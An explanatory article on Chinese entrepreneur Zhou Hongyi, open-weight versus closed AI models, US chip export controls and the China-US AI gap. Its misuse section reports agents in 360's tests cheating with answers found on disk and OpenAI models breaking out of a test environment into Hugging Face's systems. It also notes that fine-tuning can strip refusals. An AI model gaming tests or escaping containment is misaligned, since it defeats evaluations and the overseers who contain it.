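# Zhou Hongyi on open-source AI and the China-US AI race

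## Zhou Hongyi, his company and the terms of the dispute

Zhou Hongyi (born 1970) is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded and chairs the internet security company 360. He is also one of China's most quoted advocates of open artificial intelligence, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He argues that these will beat closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. He also argues that China trails the United States only slightly, mostly because it is short of chips. He wants Chinese companies to apply AI to particular industries instead of copying OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT.

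Zhou was well known in China long before AI models became prominent. In 1998 he founded 3721, a search business that sold Chinese-language keywords for web addresses. Yahoo bought it in 2004 for $120 million and put him in charge of its China operation. He left to start 360 with Qi Xiangdong in 2005. The company, which many people abroad still call Qihoo 360, began with antivirus software and later added a browser, an app store and a search engine. Its shares trade in Shanghai.

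He holds two public roles, neither of which makes him a spokesman for the government. He is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's top political advisory body, which passes no laws. In November 2024 he became chair of the first AI committee of the World Internet Conference, which holds a yearly summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The committee works on AI standards, international governance and the development of the industry. In *360集团创始人周鸿祎*, an interview for the China Securities Journal, Ren and Yang (2024) call him the only chair elected as an entrepreneur, which suggests that the committee has several chairs.

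### Open-weight and closed models

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. Open and closed models differ in who can obtain those numbers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese AI (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify. A hospital with its own servers could run such a model, and train it further on patient records, without sending those records to anyone. With a closed model, the hospital would have to send its questions to the developer's service.

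A company can release both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI keeps its strongest GPT models closed but has published the weights of a smaller one, gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model triggered a fall in American technology shares in January 2025, publishes its models' weights. The Chinese internet group Alibaba does the same for many of its Qwen models.

Zhou and most of the press call all this "open source". In software, the term means that anyone can read a program's human-written code and rebuild the program from it. Weights alone do not allow that, because rebuilding a model also requires the training data and the code that turned the data into weights, and developers usually withhold both. Many people therefore reserve "open source" for models released with all three, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and few models are. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights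 can run and adapt the model, but has no direct way to find out which texts it learned from or to repeat the training as a check.

Licences can limit openness further. In 2024 Alibaba let people download the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 but limited its use to research, so a business was not free to build a product on it. Its 2025 successor, Qwen3, came with a standard software licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. The "open source" that Zhou advocates is, strictly speaking, open-weight release on generous terms like Qwen3's.

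### Training, inference and distillation

Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer shows the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The cat sat on the", has it guess the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a base model, a general-purpose model that people can build other products on. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

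Inference is the computation needed to run a finished model. When someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter, the servers work through the weights again for each piece of a word in the reply. One letter costs very little, but every request adds to the cost, and a popular service answers an enormous number of them. Free weights spare a user the cost of training but not the cost of inference, which falls on whoever runs the model.

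A company that has downloaded a base model can specialise it by training it further on its own material, such as an insurer's old claims files. Engineers call this post-training. In distillation, the material instead comes from another model, usually a stronger one. A developer might have a strong model write out solutions to a hundred thousand mathematics problems, then train a smaller model on those solutions. The smaller model gains much of the skill at a fraction of the original cost.

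In an October 2026 interview, TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* ("Zhou Hongyi on AI"), Zhou openly acknowledged that Chinese developers have used distillation. He credited it, along with some engineering breakthroughs, with bringing Chinese models at least to the threshold of the world's top tier. He also described agents, the products his company now concentrates on, by saying that the model is the brain and the agent adds hands and feet. Because an agent has access to tools, it can take a wrong action where a model would only write something false.

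### American controls on AI chips

Training and inference both need compute, the processing power of AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. The US Commerce Department began restricting sales of high-end chips such as Nvidia's A100 to China in October 2022 and widened the rules a year later. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes how Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits, and how the Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and then announced that it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds.

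The policy loosened again that winter. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put this into effect in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials judge applications to sell China the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. They had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless the applicant could show why they should be approved.

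On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter described Kessler pressing staff to approve sales faster. Some of the resistance came from Beijing, which had reportedly urged some companies to pause their H200 purchases and use domestic chips, as eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) noted in January.

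A Chinese company that cannot import chips may still use them abroad by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or renting time in somebody else's data centre. Washington has required a licence for sales to the foreign units of Chinese companies since November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The bureau targeted renting in November 2026 with a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

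Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed summed over all the chips involved. That is roughly 760 H200s, a small installation for a leading AI developer. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

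*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as applying to data centres inside the embargoed countries. But the bureau's announcement refers to data centres in third countries, which fits the law firm's reading better.

The rule now also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a heightened risk that chips sold to those countries will end up elsewhere. There is an exception for American companies operating there. The rule also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that would have controlled the export of some model weights as well as chips. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

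### 360 on the Entity List

360 also faces separate, stricter restrictions. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) placed 360 on it from 5 June 2020, with one entry under China and another under the United Kingdom. The stated ground was a "significant risk" that the company would become involved in the "procurement of commodities and technologies for military end-use in China". The same rule lists other organisations for purchases they had already made, including ten with ties to the complex that develops China's nuclear weapons.

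Some accounts say instead that Washington listed 360 for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang. They probably confuse two decisions that the Commerce Department announced on 22 May 2020. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds Thirty Three Entities* (2020) reports that the department listed nine organisations over Xinjiang and 24 on military grounds. 360 was among the 24. In October 2022 the US Defense Department added the company to its own list of Chinese military companies.

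360's Entity List entry requires a licence for every item subject to US export rules, from chips to ordinary software, and applications face a presumption of denial. The US has eased its policy on H200 sales since January 2026, but this does little for 360 because the listing's licence requirement applies regardless of general chip policy.

The position of 360's subsidiaries is less certain. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). It suspended the change in November as part of a trade deal with China, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). If the bureau lets the suspension lapse, companies at least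 half owned by 360 will also need licences for as long as 360 stays on the list.

### What 360 sells

360 once set out to build its own general models. Dated headlines in *周鸿祎*, an index of stories about Zhou by the Chinese technology outlet DoNews, record the steps it took. In March 2023 Zhou announced a "two wings" strategy, under which 360 would secure uses for AI first while developing the core algorithms in parallel. By June it had a vision model under its Zhinao ("intelligent brain") brand. On 28 March 2024 he said that he planned to open-source a Zhinao model with 7 billion parameters and to help all Chinese models handle texts of more than 200,000 characters. A 7-billion-parameter model is small compared with one of Alibaba's open models from the following year, which has 235 billion.

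When Ren and Yang asked Zhou in November 2024 what 360 was doing with AI, he talked mainly about products. He named AI search and office tools, a children's watch with a built-in model, and systems for government offices, police forces and factories. He also said that 360 had trained the industry's first large model for security work. In August 2026 he wrote to all staff that the company was going "All in Agent" and would count AI results in annual appraisals. Two months later, when asked how much fight he had left, he said that 360 would not compete in base models and had chosen to compete in agent platforms and AI security, according to TMTPost's summary of the conversation. 360's current products include Nami Work, an agent for office tasks, and Tulongfeng, which searches software for security flaws.

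His advocacy of open models suits this business. Agents need a base model, and a good free one saves 360 the cost of training its own and the search for chips that a company on the Entity List can hardly buy from American suppliers. This commercial interest is relevant to his prediction that open models will win, but it does not make the prediction wrong.

Zhou makes his case in interviews, speeches, short videos and company publicity. He does not write papers, so his claims seldom come with a method or data set that others could check, and his figures can change without explanation. His company, 360, said in June 2026 that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. In October TMTPost put the total at more than ten thousand after three months of operation, but did not say how many had been confirmed. Its interviewer, a co-founder of the outlet,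 had known Zhou for nearly thirty years, and the published transcript has cuts that the editors did not mark. These sources are good evidence of what Zhou thinks and when he thought it, but judging whether he is right about models, chips or markets requires evidence from other people.

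## Open against closed models

Zhou's claims for open models have grown bolder. At the Harvard College China Forum in April 2024, he called the idea that they are inferior to closed ones "nonsense". According to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024), many people took this as a reply to Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu. Two weeks earlier, Zhou had announced his plan to release a small 360 model openly.

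By March 2025, DeepSeek had released R1 and Baidu had promised to open its own models. At the CPPCC session that month, Zhou said that open source would beat closed source once it gathered momentum, a prediction reported in Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek, AI model a transformative approach to global innovation*. In October 2026, according to the introduction to TMTPost's interview, he considered victory certain.

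Whether he is right depends on what counts as winning. Open models could attract most users or become the most capable in the world, and so far they have done far better at attracting users.

### How free release could lead to victory

The argument for open models starts with the training cost that free weights save. Zhou made this point on 23 October 2026, after DeepSeek announced that it would also open DeepInfer, its in-house software for running models. DeepInfer keeps a server's ordinary processors and graphics chips busy at the same time, so the same machines handle more tasks. 澎湃新闻's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026) ("Zhou Hongyi on DeepSeek's open release") reported that he called the decision a sign of technical confidence and said companies could now run AI on their own servers without training a large model from scratch.

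Low cost then brings in users and developers. Caixin described Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province who found closed models too expensive and too risky for his work. He tried open ones, settled on an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, and judged it as accurate as the closed alternatives. By mid-2024 Alibaba's library of downloadable models had 4.4 million developers. Alibaba has a commercial reason to run the library, since some of those developers go on to rent its cloud servers.

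Next, the users' improvements are supposed to make the open models better. This works less well for models than for software. A programmer who fixes a bug in the Linux operating system can send the fix back, and everyone gets it with the next version. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on patient records ends up with a private set of altered weights, which nobody can easily merge into the original.

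Published ideas do spread between developers, though. Zhou praised DeepSeek on the Chinese broadcaster CGTN for opening a new research direction "to all humanity", according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on AI research*. He meant training a model by rewarding good answers, without first showing it worked examples. The American researcher Nathan Lambert traces another case in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Researchers published Gated Delta Networks, a more efficient way for a model to handle long texts, in late 2024, and by mid-2026 related designs had reached the newest models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia. But closed developers can read the same papers and need not publish anything in return, so sharing speeds up Zhou's opponents too.

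Finally, rivals have to open their own models or lose their users. This has happened in China, where Robin Li's Baidu is the best example.

### Robin Li's case and his reversal

In 2024 Li said it made no sense to open large language models. He expected closed ones to pull further ahead as the technology advanced, and he doubted that anyone could build a profitable business on open models because they cost so much to develop. Baidu kept its ERNIE model closed and offered customers toolkits for building applications on it. Caixin noted that these customers became dependent on Baidu and could not be sure who would control their data.

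Li changed course within a year. In February 2025, weeks after R1 appeared, Baidu announced that it would open its ERNIE 4.5 models, and it did so at the end of June. Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much opening the best models helps adoption.

He gave up the policy, but that does not mean both of his arguments were wrong. He forecast that closed models would widen their lead, but the best open models have instead moved closer to the best closed ones. His doubts about profit have held up better, as the revenue figures below show.

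### Kimi K3 and the American dispute

The case for closed models faced its hardest test in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and that developers anywhere may use, copy, modify and distribute it.

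K3 beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). It did slightly worse than those models on broader measures. It was cheaper, though by less than earlier Chinese models had been. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* puts the average cost of a test task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

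K3's weights are free, but not everyone can run the model, which is too big for a single standard Nvidia AI server even when compressed. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot itself ran short of chips and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. A company in that position has a practical reason to publish its weights, because others with more chips can then serve the customers it has to turn away.

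Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, responded in a post that called K3 a very good model but open weights "inherently decelerationist". Lambert, who favours open models, thinks Ball is right about the economics. In his account, a strong free model forces closed developers to cut their prices, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors then expect less from these companies and invest less.

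OpenAI expected to burn through $25 billion in 2026, according to National Business Daily's *有人呼吁白宫“封杀”中国开源大模型* (2026) ("Some urge the White House to 'ban' Chinese open models"). If free models took away its paying customers, somebody else would have to fund the research or the research would slow down. Lambert would accept some slowing, because society would have more time to adapt and power would be less concentrated in a few companies. He does not expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

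Ball's forecast about regulation caused more anger. He guessed that the Trump administration would scare most American companies away from Chinese open models by creating legal uncertainty, for example through official warnings about hidden backdoors. He later said that this was a prediction, not advice, and that he supports open models until AI becomes too dangerous for them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, still accused the leading closed labs of asking the government to destroy their open competitors, according to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026) ("OpenAI executive criticises Kimi K3's open release, and many in Silicon Valley object").

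On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington might sanction Chinese developers of open models or put them on the Entity List. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the government's complaints concerned fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling, neither of which depends on publishing weights.

A day later 25 organisations published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. The signers included the French developer Mistral and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation, although the Chinese press called them 25 American companies. They argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They also conceded that open weights carry real risks, because developers lose control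 of weights once they are released and modified copies are hard to trace.

Many of the signers stood to gain. Dong Jielin's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* ("Three scenarios for the Chinese and American AI industries", 2026), an essay for the Economic Observer, points out that Nvidia and the cloud companies sell more computing power when models spread. Meta wants models to be a cheap input to its advertising business.

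*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signers by 2 August, including OpenAI. OpenAI's signature makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between open and closed companies.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement the company published on 27 July. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he argued that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that open weights make this harder to prevent. The developer of an open-weight model can hardly enforce safeguards or see what users do, and can never recall a release. Amodei therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

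### The Chinese debate

In the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China was committed to open-source AI and its global spread. Lambert, who follows Chinese labs closely, knew of no earlier public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. Days later, Alibaba announced that it would open a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model, although it had usually kept its largest models closed.

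Lambert doubts that openness was ever the main goal of most Chinese labs. He thinks they published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers in California. Ball attributes three quarters of Beijing's tolerance of open models to a failure to see the dangers, and most of the rest to a shortage of chips for serving customers. That shortage would make Chinese openness partly a by-product of American export controls.

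Both explanations suggest the policy could change. A lab that becomes famous and gets enough chips has less to gain from giving away its best model. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists at Stanford, mentions media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open models. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* suggested that Xi's speech might be the high point of official enthusiasm, because Beijing had not yet had to deal with a truly frightening open model.

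Hou Hong, a management scholar at Peking University, looked for a compromise between the companies' interests and the country's. In August, he proposed in 财新网's *Kimi K3之后* ("After Kimi K3") that the outflow of open models be limited through the market instead of by decree. Moonshot was already experimenting with one way to do this, charging more when others distribute its model.

Zhou's forecast depends on how this debate ends. Existing weights will remain available whatever Beijing decides, but they will quickly become outdated if Chinese developers stop publishing new ones.

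### Users, revenue and capability

In the October interview Zhou said that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in both usage and market share because they are open. He has good evidence on usage. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers use many models through one account. National Business Daily calculated that the Chinese models in OpenRouter's rankings processed 36.11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the week of 13 to 19 July 2026. They had been used more than the American models for twelve weeks running, and the five most used models were all Chinese.

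Chinese open models rose from less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025 to 46 per cent in June 2026, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *闭源和开源正在撞上* (2026) ("Closed and open source are colliding"). Dong reports that Chinese models also account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models.

These figures cover only part of the market. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models, and it does not count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, which inflates China's share. It also misses companies that run open models on their own servers, which has the opposite effect. Token counts also overstate the use of models that write long answers, and Ball found K3 "very token hungry".

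Zhou's claim is wrong if market share means revenue. On Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, Chinese open models receive less than 4 per cent of what users spend, according to Dong. Wang says that open models in general run a third of active AI applications but earn 4 per cent of the revenue. Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of more than $47 billion in May.

| Measure | Result | Who leads |
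|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter traffic, June 2026 (Wang) | Chinese open models 46% | Chinese models ahead of American ones by July |
| Hugging Face downloads (Dong) | Chinese open models 41% | Strong Chinese position |
| Spending on Vercel (Dong) | Chinese open models under 4% | Other models, by far |

He may also give openness too much credit. Someone who uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter never downloads the weights and may just like the price. An analyst who writes as Jukan, quoted by IT之家, attributes DeepSeek's low prices to efficient operation, which a closed company could achieve too. Openness does help, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price. But the price advantage is shrinking. Wang cites an index that weights prices by what customers spend, in which closed models have fallen from $3.07 per million tokens while open ones have risen from $0.66.

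Closed models still lead on capability. In July, Lambert ranked Anthropic first among developers, OpenAI second and Moonshot third, a few months behind by his estimate. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all closed. Zhou was right in 2024 that open models need not be mediocre, and K3 outperformed most of the closed models of its day. But a customer whose work needs the very best model still has to pay for a closed one.

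### The misuse objection

Zhou's October interview also contains a strong argument against his own position. He says that AI will certainly escape human control and that the only question is how much damage it will do. A human hacker who scores 100 points is rare, he says, but an agent that scores 80 never sleeps and can be copied a thousand times. He believes people will be unable to fend off such automated attacks. If he is right, letting anyone download the model that drives the agent seems reckless.

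Much of what Zhou says about escape applies to closed models as well. Developers train agents by rewarding them for reaching a goal, and Zhou thinks that a strong enough goal overrides moral rules added later. In 360's own tests, agents that found the answers elsewhere on the disk used them to cheat. In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, even though the weights of both models were secret.

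The developer of a closed model can respond to deliberate misuse by watching for suspicious requests, blocking accounts and quickly tightening the safeguards. Nobody can do this for a copy on an attacker's own computer, and a little further training can stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Zhou says Americans talk about open source as if it were nuclear proliferation, with any petty crook able to launch an attack. He replies that misuse by bad people is not the AI's fault and that this kind of failure can be isolated. But it is hard to see who could isolate it once the weights are published.

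He also questions the motives behind the warnings. He says American companies are calling for a slowdown partly for publicity, while speeding up their own development. He thinks they want strict rules to keep latecomers out, much as nuclear powers want to ban proliferation, and tougher sanctions to slow China's open releases. But he rejects the view, held by some in China, that the whole subject is an American trap. He says the danger of losing control of AI is real, even if the stories about it are exaggerated.

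This suspicion has some basis. Sacks makes the same charge from inside Trump's circle, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observes that some American measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic compete while doing little to govern the technology. Amodei openly wants to deny China advanced chips and stop large-scale distillation, which would slow Chinese developers. But he also opposes a ban on their open models, and his proposed tests would apply to Anthropic too.

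A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Zhou called Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June 2026 while promoting 360's own system, as Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) reported. Having said that, it is hard for him to dismiss other people's warnings about proliferation.

His practical answer is to use AI for defence. In May 2025 he was already telling a forum in Tianjin that security models should keep other models in check, according to Huanqiu's report (2025). The Hugging Face break-in gave him a good example. The company's security team asked leading American closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack.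 A defender who depends on a closed model may be unable to use it when responding to an attack.

GLM 5.2 was useful in the same incident because no outside company could stop it from handling attack code, and a criminal would value it for the same reason. Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers depends on how fast each side can act. Hugging Face had a skilled security team, but a small hospital with ten-year-old software may take months to patch a flaw after an attacker's agent finds it.

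Biology is an even harder case. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Zhou's answer comes from computer security and does not address this risk. It gives defenders a good reason to want open models, but it does not show that every model is safe to publish.

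Lambert's position is more cautious than Zhou's and easier to defend. He thinks even an open release of Mythos would have done relatively little harm in July 2026, but he expects later models to be much more dangerous. He therefore wants the strongest models to be closed at first, with open ones following some months later, so that people have time to find the dangers and fix vulnerable systems. This works only while open models stay behind. If they also won on capability, as Zhou's prediction seems to imply, defenders would lose those months.

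## How far China lags and how much of it is chips

Zhou has described the gap between Chinese and American models at least six times since 2023, but has seldom measured it the same way. At first he compared Chinese models with particular OpenAI models. Later he gave the gap in months and years, and by October 2026 he was mostly discussing its causes.

### Zhou's estimates

Launching a 360 chatbot on 13 June 2023, Zhou said that Chinese models already matched GPT-3.5 and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination", according to *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* (Lv, 2023). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 the previous November, so he was putting China roughly half a year behind. On 16 February 2024, just after OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora, he said only that Chinese models seemed close to GPT-3.5 (China Daily, 2024). By the same measure, the lag had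 grown to more than 14 months.

About a week later he forecast that China could narrow the gap within one or two years. Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* reported that he thought it would be hard for now to build a general model better than GPT-4, but that Chinese models could beat it in some specialised fields. He expected Chinese teams to learn fast, and Asia Financial's *China Can Narrow AI Gap on US by 2026, Cyber Chief Claims* quotes him as saying that they could easily follow when others published papers or released open-source projects. That is a good reason to expect China to catch up, but a weaker reason to expect it to overtake, because it would have less of others' work to follow as it approached the lead.

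In November 2024 Zhou said the AI gap between China and the US was narrower than people commonly believed. He divided AI development into computing power, algorithms, software and data, and said China lagged mainly in computing power because of limits on its chip technology (Zheng, 2024, *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path*). He did not give a figure.

In March 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had appeared, Zhou said the gap between Chinese and American models had shrunk from at most two years to one year and then to three months. He considered Chinese models level with OpenAI's o1 but behind its successor, o3, and did not claim a lasting lead for China. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release the full model until April 2025, so Zhou was comparing Chinese models with one the public could not yet use.

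In October 2026 Zhou said that the gap in algorithms was narrowing and that compute was holding China back. Chinese computing power was improving quickly, he said, but the total was still well below that of the leaders abroad, according to TMTPost. He also suspected American companies of publicising benchmark scores and self-improving AI partly to show that they were still ahead of China.

Zhou has blamed chips for China's lag since at least November 2024, but the lag implied by his remarks has ranged from three months to two years.

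### Released models, unreleased models and compute

The most recent estimate from a specialist outside the Chinese industry is close to Zhou's lowest. National Business Daily reported that in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Nathan Lambert put the gap at three to five months, shorter than the six to nine that observers had commonly assumed. He had met Moonshot's team in China that April. His figure is a judgement of how long Chinese developers take to match American ones, and other specialists could reasonably compare different models.

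Tang Jie, chief AI scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, had given a gloomier view in January at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. He said the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek.

Lambert and Tang could both be right. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese lab finishes and releases an equally good one in August. The public sees a gap of four months, but the Chinese lab is seven months behind. If the American lab had waited until July, the public gap would have been one month, but the Chinese lab would still have been seven months behind.

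Unreleased models do exist. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was not yet public. But outsiders cannot measure how far ahead such models are, so the evidence supports little more than Tang's "may". Chinese labs also have models in development, although they tend to publish their best ones sooner.

Measuring the lag in months can also be misleading, because the number could shrink while the difference in what the models can do stays the same. If models improve twice as fast as before, a lag of four months covers as much progress as eight months used to.

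The gap in compute is much larger. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January conference that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. The lag is still only a few months because following takes less compute than leading. The leader has to run all the experiments that fail, while a follower can read about the ones that worked and train on the leader's outputs. Lambert likewise thinks that American labs spend heavily on pushing the frontier, while Chinese labs concentrate on catching up cheaply.

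The shortage therefore hurts research on future models more than it hurts today's releases. Lin said that OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of compute into the next generation, while Chinese labs were using most of theirs to serve customers each day.

The conference also produced a widely quoted estimate that China had less than a 20 per cent chance of leading, but reports disagree on what the number referred to. eWeek reported it as the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) attributes the estimate to Lin and others and applies it to leading the next paradigm, such as a new model architecture or long-term memory. It adds that the industry rated China's chances as high where others had already proved that an approach worked. Under this narrower version,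 a Chinese company could take the lead with known methods without contradicting the estimate.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to China's rise in electric cars. But he said this would take better chipmaking, wider use of AI by businesses and more willingness to take risks in research.

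More chips would let Chinese labs run more experiments, but managers would still have to fund ideas that might fail, which Zhou's explanation leaves out. Having too few chips also makes those risks harder to take, because a lab that needs nearly all its chips to serve customers has little compute left for experiments.

### Training on American chips, running on Chinese ones

In the October interview, Zhou proposed that China cope with the shortage by borrowing America's "advanced weapons" for training during a transition and using Chinese chips for inference.

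This makes technical sense, because a chip good enough for inference is easier to build than one for training. The chips that train a large model must constantly exchange updates to its weights, so one slow connection or failed chip can delay the rest. For inference, an operator can put complete copies of the model on separate groups of chips. If one group fails, the others keep running, and the operator can make up for weaker chips by installing more.

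Training and inference overlap. Much of today's training involves rewarding a model for good answers, and producing those answers is inference, so Chinese chips could take over part of the training too.

Chinese companies are already trying to train models on Chinese chips. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* ("DeepSeek reveals that Ascend earns 118 yuan per card per hour"), 赵 (2026) reports that several sources say DeepSeek will train its next model on Huawei's next generation of Ascend chips. 赵 considers training on these chips far harder than using them for inference. If DeepSeek succeeds, the transition to Chinese chips could be short.

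Until China can make good substitutes for American training chips, Zhou's plan depends on the United States, whose restrictions he wants China to outlast. During that period, China needs the chips most and Washington gains most from withholding them. When TMTPost published the interview on 14 October, Chinese developers could still hope to import H200s or rent chips abroad, though few H200s had arrived by July. Five weeks after the interview, the new American rule restricted renting.

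On 24 November Caixin's Chinese site reported that Washington had also blacklisted several South-East Asian companies, including Megaspeed, and that one of them had links to Alibaba. The headline is listed among the related stories in 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek opens its production inference code for Huawei's Ascend platform"). Chinese developers can keep using the American chips they already own, but these will fall further behind the newest ones each year.

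### DeepSeek's figures from Huawei's chips

The evidence is better for the inference half of the plan. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek announced on WeChat that it was open-sourcing the code it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and it published operating data with the code on GitHub. According to National Business Daily, DeepSeek said its own business had shown that the new generation of Chinese chips could serve AI models to the highest standard.

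Two days later Zhou discussed the figures in a video. According to 凤凰网科技's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek与华为联手* (2026) ("Zhou Hongyi on DeepSeek and Huawei joining forces"), he argued that China could support a world-class AI service without first matching Nvidia's chips. He stressed that the figures came from real customers instead of a laboratory test.

The data cover two hours on the afternoon of 1 December, when DeepSeek was running its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. DeepSeek compared it with a rival system it did not name. 赵 infers that the rival system used Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because the code supports that family of chips.

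| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rival system |
|---|---|---|
| New input processed per card per second | 26,000 tokens | 78,000 tokens |
| Median delay before the first token of a reply | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Revenue per card per hour, off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

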